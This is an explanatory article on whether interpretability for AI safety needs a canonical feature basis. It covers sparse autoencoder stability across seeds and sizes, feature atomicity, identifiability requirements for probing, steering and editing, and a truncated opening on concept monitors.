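# Whether interpretability for safety requires a canonical feature basis

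## What is a canonical feature basis, and do current methods find one?

A canonical feature basis is a hypothetical single set of basic units that together capture everything a neural network represents. Every sound method would find the same units, and none of them would split into simpler ones. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Safety researchers would like to use such units to watch for a known dangerous concept while a model runs, search a model for objectives its developers did not intend, strengthen or remove a behaviour, and explain why a model gave a particular answer. The most ambitious plan is to list everything the model represents and check the list. Current tools do not find a canonical basis, so whether these uses need one is a practical question.

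### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. The activation can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because experiments on it require little compute.

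Individual neurons, each of which supplies one number, were early candidates for the basic units. They turned out to be poor ones because knowing that a neuron is active can tell an observer very little. Anthropic's summary of the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

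Researchers therefore moved from single neurons to patterns across many neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual supposition is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one projects the activation onto that direction. To strengthen it, one adds more of the direction to the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the strong version of this supposition as

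$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature on this input. They regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, since some representations seem to need several dimensions at once or a curved shape.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a language model with 768 dimensions plausibly needs to represent far more than 768 properties of text. It can do this if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The interference stays small because only a few features are present in any one input. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated properties, since each neuron takes part in many features. But Barez and colleagues still class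 it as a hypothesis for large language models, because such neurons can arise without superposition, and the methods that look for overlapping features can return interpretable ones even where there is none.

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to look for more directions than the space has dimensions. The learned set of directions is called a dictionary, and the aim is to approximate every activation by a sum of a few of its entries. The word "basis" is used loosely here, since a basis in linear algebra has exactly as many members as the space has dimensions, and any vector has exactly one expansion in it. With more directions than dimensions, the same activation has infinitely many expansions, and only the requirement that few entries be active narrows them down.

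### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The standard tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active dictionary entries at a time. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

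$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ and the offset $b^{\text{enc}}$ turn it into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the size of the dictionary and usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero and allows no negative values. The result, $f(x)$, gives which dictionary entries are active and how strongly. The decoder scales each active entry's direction, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, by the entry's strength, then adds the scaled directions and a constant offset $b^{\text{dec}}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is one entry together with its encoder and decoder weights.

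Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ on having many or strongly active latents, weighted by $\lambda$. The third, weighted by $\alpha$, appears only in some designs, often to revive latents that have stopped activating. Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early ReLU type penalises the sum of the latent activations. TopK drops that penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

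The experimenter chooses the size $m$. Anthropic's 2023 work, for example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, not whether the latents are meaningful or match the units the model computes with. A latent is therefore part of the tool, and may not match a feature of the model. Researchers usually attach a meaning to it afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is most active or by asking a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

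### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it has three properties:

- It is unique: there are no variant sets, so every sound method or training run finds the same one, apart from the order and scale of its members.
- It is complete: nothing the model represents is missing from it.
- It is atomic: no member breaks down into simpler meaningful members.

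The three properties are independent. Two training runs could learn exactly the same features and both miss many others, and a complete set could consist of features that split into simpler ones. Much confusion comes from treating evidence against one property as evidence against all three.

Earlier work had conjectured that a sufficiently large SAE would find the "true features" of a model, an idea that Leask and colleagues trace to *Towards Monosemanticity*. If so, the results would stop changing once the dictionary was large enough. But *Towards Monosemanticity* also gave the first reason for doubt, which was feature splitting: some latents split into several when the dictionary was enlarged. For example, one latent that responded to base64 (a way of encoding data as text) became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Anthropic's summary described dictionary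 size as a "knob" that varies the resolution at which one sees the model. That is hard to reconcile with there being a correct size, but splitting could still stop at some size, leaving features that don't divide further. The experiments of the following years largely tested whether this happens.

### Uniqueness: the same data with another seed

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If SAEs found a canonical set, two runs that differ only in the seed should end with the same latents, except possibly for their order.

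*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity of the pairs (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They computed one pairing from the encoder weights and another from the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42% of the Pythia latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

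Many of the remaining "orphan" latents have clear meanings and are not just junk specific to one run. One orphan in the Pythia experiment responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts where the latent is active, but the latent's alignment with its partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have no latent for these abbreviations and no indication that one was missing.

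Comparing an SAE with more training runs only slowly reduces the share of its latents that have no match. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in a given one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. They also found that overlap rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew. The "true features" conjecture would lead one to expect more overlap in larger dictionaries.

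How much SAEs overlap depends heavily on the set-up. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a close match in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute this higher overlap to smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. Their own comparison on GPT-2 supports at least the second explanation, since designs with a ReLU-style penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK did. The 30% figure therefore doesn't hold for all SAEs, but it does come from the kind that people would be likely to use in practice (large, TopK, trained on a reasonably capable model).

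Good reconstruction does not guarantee agreement either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on varying amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought reconstruction close to the reference's level, but only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Some of the mismatch is surely due to undertraining, since the match rate was still climbing. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the match becomes perfect as data grows. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features up to reordering. That is the point in dispute, so the theorem cannot settle it.

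Nobody knows in advance which features an SAE should find in a real model, so *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs could recover a known dictionary from artificial activations generated with it. TopK SAEs recovered a dictionary of 3,072 directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true directions, but the average was only 0.18 for a dictionary of 12,288. Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others, as concepts in natural text are. Choi and colleagues report that their own training method does far better in both cases, but they concede that it is unclear which of their artificial settings resembles a real model.

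### Completeness: what a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested dictionaries for completeness by comparing them with larger ones, using a method they call SAE stitching. The ideal comparison would be with a full list of what the model represents, but no such list exists.

The method relies on an SAE's output being a sum of contributions, one from each latent. One can therefore add the contribution of a single latent from a large SAE to the output of a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the small SAE without much harm to the reconstruction.

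Trying every combination would take too long, so the latents were sorted by a simple rule of thumb. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding a novel latent usually helped, while adding any other latent usually hurt.

Leask and colleagues applied this method to eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries that double in size from 768 latents to 98,304. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the 768-latent one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29 where the phrase occurs and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its overall error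 by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues could also move step by step from the 768-latent dictionary to the one with 12,288 by first adding unmatched latents and then swapping groups of related ones. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

Although dictionaries vary with the seed, most of these novel latents must come from the difference in size. Among these GPT-2 SAEs, two dictionaries of the same size differ in about 6% of their latents by the 0.7 criterion, whereas 43% of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary are new relative to the smaller one.

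Stitching can show that a small dictionary is incomplete, because it lacks features that a larger one has, but it cannot show that the largest dictionary is complete. The squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and it was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21. Some of the remaining error may come from latents that are present but inaccurate, or from structure that no sum of fixed directions would capture, so it does not measure how many features are missing. The line between novel and reconstruction latents is also somewhat arbitrary. The same procedure worked on a pair of ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the threshold that separated helpful from harmful additions was 0.4.

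### Atomicity: taking latents apart

In the stitching experiments, some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in the smaller one at once, as though combining them. This conflicts with the idea, suggested by feature splitting, that larger dictionaries just divide features into finer ones.

Enlarging a dictionary can make its latents less atomic, because the sparsity penalty favours descriptions with fewer active latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each value, can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary has room for nine latents, one for each combination, so "blue square" needs only one active latent. The penalty favours this second arrangement, even though blue and square are the simpler units and the nine combinations add no information.

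To see how common such compounds are, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is a BatchTopK SAE trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE instead of a model's activations. If the large SAE's latents were atoms, a much smaller dictionary should have trouble rebuilding their directions from a few parts each. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four meta-latents for each.

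The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, whose parts include meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy. A latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether such decompositions make sense in general, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. Across 1,000 latents, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, so much of what looks new in a large dictionary is a combination of what a small one already contains.

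"Decompose" may be too strong a word here. The parts leave nearly half of the variance unexplained. The parts for Einstein also include electricity and words that begin with a capital E, and those for a phone's operating system include Californian cities. These look more like associations with the concept than pieces of it. Someone also had to choose the meta-SAE's size, so there is no special reason to treat its entries as the atoms. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic.

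How far SAE latents fall short of being atomic depends on the training method. *Matryoshka* SAEs train a nest of dictionaries of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the activation by itself, which discourages latents that combine several features. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest such dictionary, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. *MetaSAEs* (2026) goes further by penalising latents that are easy to rebuild from parts during training. On this evidence, atomicity is a matter of degree, and no design has yet produced a dictionary that fully resists decomposition.

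Sparsity has a second effect on the boundaries between latents, which Barez and colleagues call absorption. A dictionary may contain a general latent for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but activating only the specific latent is sparser. The specific latent therefore encodes the general information as well, and the general one stays inactive. In such cases, what a latent covers depends on which other latents are in the dictionary.

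### What recurs from one dictionary to the next

Even so, the result of a training run is not necessarily arbitrary. The most thorough study of what stays the same when the seed changes is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. All runs used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

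On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs, and most latents appeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The paper's two tables for this setting differ slightly, with 45% or 52% of latents stable and 8% or 10% unstable. This is much more stability than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to agree as well. The unstable share varied widely within the newer study. It never exceeded about 4% in Gemma-2 2B but reached 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M with 65,536 latents. As training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in the main setting fell and then levelled off at around 8%.

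The design of the SAE makes a large difference, and it comes at a price, as their comparison on GPT-2 shows:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

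HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity at once. The oldest type of SAE is by far the most reproducible across seeds, but it reconstructs activations least accurately. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction quality alone would favour the designs whose latents depend most on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the two groups matter to the model. They switched off a random set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable latents being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the stable latents made the reconstruction much less accurate, while removing the unstable ones barely changed its accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when they fed the damaged reconstructions back into the model.

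The groups also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". Typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns, or to phrases such as "no longer". Latents that fail to recur may still be important, because both tests of importance average over ordinary text, and a latent for something rare would score low on them whatever it meant. One-off latents can also be specific and sensible, as the Supreme Court latent in Paulo and Belrose's experiment shows.

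A control experiment gives the stability measure some credibility. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the stable group of latents shrank sharply, yet automatic descriptions of these SAEs' latents could still score well. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything in the model. Reappearance across seeds is better evidence, though it isn't proof.

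Their most interesting result is that the unstable latents, which individually almost never reappear in another run, collectively occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. The main directions of the region found with one seed described the unstable latents found with another almost as well. This region is somewhat smaller than the one the stable latents occupy. When equal numbers of latents from each group were compared, the unstable ones effectively spanned 59 to 65% of the full 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 80%.

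Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on sums of these features recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed, but a given latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The plane itself recurred across runs, but the directions learned within it varied because the twenty can be replaced by other directions in the same plane with little loss.

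On this account, changing the seed often changes the axes an SAE uses to describe a region, but not the region itself. The space the latents span together is then at least approximately unique, even though the individual latents are not. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results do not prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

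## How can one tell whether a use needs a canonical basis?

Dictionaries that change with the seed and the chosen size are a problem only for someone whose conclusions change with them. Two maps of a town may have grids turned at different angles. They give different grid references for the station and the church but the same distance between them, so a person who wants to know the distance can use either map. The same reasoning provides a test for any use of interpretability:

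1. State the quantity that the use requires, precisely enough that one could in principle calculate it.
2. Collect the dictionaries that the available evidence cannot tell apart.
3. Check whether the quantity has the same value in all of them.

If all adequate dictionaries lead to the same answer, any of them will do. If they lead to different answers, the user needs more evidence or stronger assumptions to rule some out. More than one dictionary can remain, as long as those that do lead to the same answer.

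This test uses concepts from *Position*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026). They argue that interpretability should adopt the language of causal inference, the study of what data can show about causes and effects. Their argument is partly against researchers who judge methods only by success on a chosen task. They call the target quantity the estimand. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses, here dictionaries, that cannot be told apart with the available ways of interacting with the model. An estimand is identifiable if it is the same throughout a class and differs between classes. Measuring it then shows which class is correct, but not which member.

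### How much the evidence leaves open

An equivalence class can be very large. Take an autoencoder with encoder $r$ and decoder $q$, and let $a$ be any transformation of its latents that one can undo. Joshi and colleagues point out that

$$\lVert x - q(r(x)) \rVert^2 = \lVert x - (q \circ a)\,(a^{-1} \circ r)(x) \rVert^2$$

On the right, the new encoder applies $a^{-1}$ after $r$, and the new decoder reverses this with $a$ before applying $q$. Both autoencoders give the same reconstruction for every input, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either one, but the new latents may be blends of the old ones. For example, if one latent stood for speech and another for music in the first autoencoder, the second may have two latents that each respond to both.

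An SAE has less freedom, because most remixings would make its latents less sparse. The comparisons between seeds show that sparsity doesn't narrow the class to one member in practice, though it can under certain mathematical conditions.

New kinds of evidence also shrink the class. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. People can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but they can with a magnet. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a latent stands for sentiment or for topic if the two always change together in the data. A use that fails the test today might therefore pass after a better experiment.

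Applying the test to real SAEs requires some judgement. Two SAEs never have exactly the same loss, so researchers have to decide how large a difference they can ignore. They also can't list every SAE in the class, but they can train several with different seeds, sizes and designs and compare the answers. Leask and colleagues already advise practitioners to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task, so the comparison need not take much extra work.

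Disagreement among the dictionaries shows that the evidence does not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because SAEs trained in similar ways may all lack the same feature and therefore agree on a wrong answer. Comparing dictionaries mainly tests whether a use depends on the basis being unique. A separate check is needed for features that all the dictionaries lack.

### Three kinds of causal claim

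The evidence a use requires also depends on the kind of claim it involves. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

**Association.** Let $h$ be the model's representation of a prompt at one layer, and let $y$ record whether the model refuses. An experimenter collects prompts labelled by outcome and checks whether $h$ helps to predict refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, one can decode refusal from this layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both $h$ and the outcome.

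**Intervention.** The experimenter now replaces the activations $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. The $do$ means that the experimenter set the value. If the two probabilities differ, changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. Other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

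The answer to a **counterfactual** question applies only to one observed run. Suppose a particular jailbreak $x_0$ has produced a harmful answer, and we want to know what change to the activation $h$ would have made the model refuse. We then need $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$, the outcome for that same prompt had $h$ been $\tilde h$. In Pearl's procedure, one infers the background factors behind the observed run, changes the activation, and then works out the result with those factors held fixed.

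Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping activations carries out only the middle step of this procedure. One could object that a network with fixed weights and no random sampling has no hidden background factors, so rerunning the same prompt with the changed activation is enough. They don't rule this out, since their list of open questions includes when such swaps match true counterfactuals in language models.

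The wording of published claims often suggests a higher rung than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the methods support. A language model made the initial annotations under human oversight, partly by assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a rung, so the study measures loose wording more than false results.

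Even evidence from the right rung can be consistent with several answers. Suppose that adding a vector to the activations reliably causes refusal. This interventional evidence supports the claim that the vector can control refusal, but not that it is *the* refusal direction, because other vectors may work equally well. One can use the ladder to choose an experiment, but how much one can conclude from the result depends on the equivalence class.

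### What different tasks require

Joshi and colleagues propose that tasks differ in how much ambiguity they can tolerate. Their table gives the minimum level of identification for three tasks, to which the last column here adds an explanation:

| Task | Level required | What may differ between two representations |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | Any invertible linear remixing of all coordinates, plus an offset |
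| Steering | Blockwise | Remixing among the coordinates that belong to one concept |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | The order of the coordinates and the scaling of each one |

The requirements become stricter from top to bottom, and a representation that meets the last also meets the other two. The elementwise level corresponds closely to uniqueness. No row covers completeness or whether individual elements are atomic.

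#### Classification

One can prove the first row in a line. A linear probe multiplies an activation $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose a second representation has coordinates $Mx$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. A probe on the second representation with weights $M^{-\mathsf{T}}w$ (the transpose of the inverse of $M$, times $w$) produces exactly the same score:

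$$(M^{-\mathsf{T}}w)\cdot(Mx) = w^{\mathsf{T}}M^{-1}Mx = w\cdot x$$

For example, let $x = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$, which gives a score of $3 - 1 = 2$. If $M$ replaces the first coordinate with the sum of both, the activation becomes $(4, 1)$, the matching weights become $(1, -2)$, and the score is still $4 - 2 = 2$. A constant offset in the coordinates only shifts the threshold. Every input therefore gets the same classification, however much $M$ mixes the coordinates.

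The equation guarantees that a matching probe exists, but not that training will find it from limited examples. Many training methods penalise large weights or allow only a few nonzero weights, and these methods can work better in one coordinate system than in another.

Nor does the equation apply directly to two dictionaries of different sizes, since no invertible matrix connects them. A similar argument does. Let the columns of $D$ be a dictionary's directions and let $f$ list the strengths of its latents. If the dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly, so that $x = Df$ (leaving out the constant offset), then

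$$w \cdot x = w \cdot (Df) = (D^{\mathsf{T}}w)\cdot f$$

and the weights $D^{\mathsf{T}}w$ recover the probe's score from the latents. With an imperfect reconstruction $\hat x$, the score is off by $w \cdot (x - \hat x)$. This can be large for one concept even when the average reconstruction error is small. Classification through a dictionary thus requires a limited kind of completeness, in that the dictionary must preserve the concept in question.

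#### Steering

A block is a group of coordinates that together carry one concept. Suppose that three dimensions of activation space jointly carry sentiment. One researcher may describe this subspace with one set of axes and a second researcher with a rotated set. If the columns of $U$ are the first set, at right angles and of length 1, then $UU^{\mathsf{T}}x$ is the sentiment part of an activation. Rotating the axes by $R$ changes nothing:

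$$(UR)(UR)^{\mathsf{T}} = U R R^{\mathsf{T}} U^{\mathsf{T}} = UU^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Both researchers can therefore remove the same part of the activation or add the same vector to it. They might still disagree about what each axis means, and the evidence for the subspace wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Blending across blocks does more harm. If a coordinate mixes sentiment with topic, someone who turns it up to make a text more cheerful may also change its topic. Joshi and colleagues say only that steering "may benefit" from blockwise identification when related concepts share a subspace.

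#### Knowledge editing

An editor might want a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without changing any other fact. If two coordinates each mix the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, changing either coordinate moves both buildings. The editor needs a coordinate for the individual fact, which is why the requirement is elementwise. This reasoning assumes that the edit goes through learned coordinates. The editing method ROME changes the model's weights directly, so it is less clear that the requirement applies to it.

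### A worked example with coloured shapes

The earlier example of coloured shapes, which comes from Leask and colleagues, is simple enough for a complete test. Each object is red, green or blue, and is a circle, square or triangle. The activation for an object is a colour vector plus a shape vector, so a blue square has

$$x = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$$

Assume all six vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Call the dictionary with six separate latents A and the one with nine combined latents B. The "blue square" latent in B has the direction $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$.

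Both dictionaries reconstruct all nine possible activations exactly, so reconstruction accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The sparsity penalty is lower for B, but that penalty is part of the training method and is not evidence about how the model represents objects.

| Question | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object blue? | Yes, if "blue" is active | Yes, if any of the three blue latents is active | Yes |
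| How many features are there? | 6 | 9 | No |
| Is "blue" on the list? | Yes | No | No |
| What is left of a blue square after one active latent is set to zero? | A square without a colour, if the latent is "blue" | Nothing | No |
| Which vector turns blue into red? | $c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}}$ | $c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}}$ | Yes |

**Is the object blue?** A probe with weights $w = c_{\text{blue}}$ scores every blue object 1 and every other object 0. In dictionary A, $D^{\mathsf{T}}w$ puts a weight of 1 on "blue" and 0 on the rest. In B, it puts a weight of 1 on "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". Both dictionaries give the same scores for all nine objects, so this use needs neither a unique dictionary nor an atomic one. But a monitor using B has to combine the three latents, because "blue square" alone would miss every blue circle and blue triangle.

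The guarantee covers only concepts that a linear probe can read from the activation. For example, a category might include blue squares and red circles but exclude blue circles and red squares. Adding two of B's latents identifies this category. With A, no weighted sum works, because the scores of a blue square and a red circle always add up to the same total as those of a blue circle and a red square. The original activations have the same limitation. B avoids it because its encoder has already detected combinations, which is a nonlinear step.

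**How many features are there?** Nothing in the nine activations favours the answer six. Preferring it because A's latents are simpler applies atomicity as an extra criterion. The number of dimensions the activations span, however, doesn't depend on the dictionary. It is five rather than six because every combination of the activations contains equal total amounts of colour and shape. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar kind of stability in the region covered by unstable latents.

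**Is "blue" on the list?** B has no entry for blue because its latents are compounds, although one can read blue from it perfectly. Both dictionaries are complete for these nine objects, in that they lose no information. A person who searched B's list for a worrying concept and found no entry could not conclude that the model fails to represent it.

**What happens when one latent is set to zero?** Setting "blue" to zero in A changes the activation of a blue square to $s_{\text{square}}$, and would also remove the colour from a blue circle. Setting "blue square" to zero in B removes both colour and shape from the blue square and leaves the blue circle unchanged. No setting of B's latents produces $s_{\text{square}}$ alone, because each of B's directions contains as much colour as shape.

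Turning a blue square into a red one, however, adds the same vector, $c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}}$, to the activation in both dictionaries. In A, one switches "blue" off and "red" on, and in B, one switches "blue square" off and "red square" on. The vector in B is also the same for circles and triangles. An intervention defined as a change to the activation can therefore carry over from one dictionary to another even when "set this latent to zero" does not.

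One more observation could distinguish the dictionaries. Suppose the model processes a patch of blue with no shape and its activation is $c_{\text{blue}}$. Dictionary A can reconstruct this activation exactly but B cannot, so the observation rules out B. The patch serves the same purpose as the magnet in the iron filings example. Other dictionaries that fit all ten activations may remain.

### How well the proposed requirements hold up

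*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test on real models. Four of the six researchers also worked on *Position*. The team generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the SAE latents. By Mueller and colleagues' criteria, the SAEs had identified the concepts up to a linear transformation, which is what classification requires. The SAEs had not identified the concepts up to order and sign, because each concept was spread over many latents. A classifier's performance generally kept improving until it used about ten latents. The dictionaries therefore supported classification without providing one latent per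 concept, which fits the distinction between the first and last rows of the table.

Steering was harder than one would expect from the table. Most latents responded to only one concept, so Mueller and colleagues expected that steering with the best latent for a concept would not affect other concepts. They divided the effect of steering on the intended concept by its total effect on the other concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the training data. A ratio below 1 means that the side effects together were larger than the intended effect.

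Blended latents don't obviously explain the side effects, because the latents were selective as detectors. The side effects seem to come from how later layers process the change. Finding the right coordinates for a concept is evidence of association, which doesn't establish what an intervention such as steering will do. But the experiment covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, and it measured side effects with probes on the final layer instead of judging generated text.

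Other work suggests that the steering requirement may be too strict in some cases. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ as $\alpha J v$. Here $J$ is a matrix that describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

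$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Whenever a steering vector has some effect, infinitely many others with different directions have the same effect, to a first approximation, so someone who only observes outputs can't tell them apart. Any of them could be used to make answers politer, even one that lies partly outside the subspace for politeness, but identifying which direction represents politeness would require more evidence.

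Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and measured the change in trait scores using Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the size of a difference. The average was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

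These results are compatible with a large equivalence class but don't establish one. A random vector may have a small effect rather than exactly zero effect. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that does nothing on one prompt may do something on another. And a politeness classifier would not detect a side effect on, say, factual accuracy. Whether two steering vectors count as equivalent depends on which side effects matter to the user.

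Only the classification requirement of the three follows from a short proof, and that proof covers which probes exist, not which ones training will find. Joshi and colleagues present the table as a proposal. They leave open which equivalence classes are the weakest that suffice in practice for reliable steering or knowledge editing, and whether researchers can train representations to meet a particular task's requirements.

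## Does monitoring for a known concept need a canonical basis?

A monitor for a known concept does not need a canonical basis, and the most common kind does not use a dictionary. The monitor classifies whether a prompt or answer contains something specified in advance, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A suitable probe for this exists whichever basis is used. Experiments are needed to determine whether a dictionary helps training find that probe.

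### From labelled examples to an alarm

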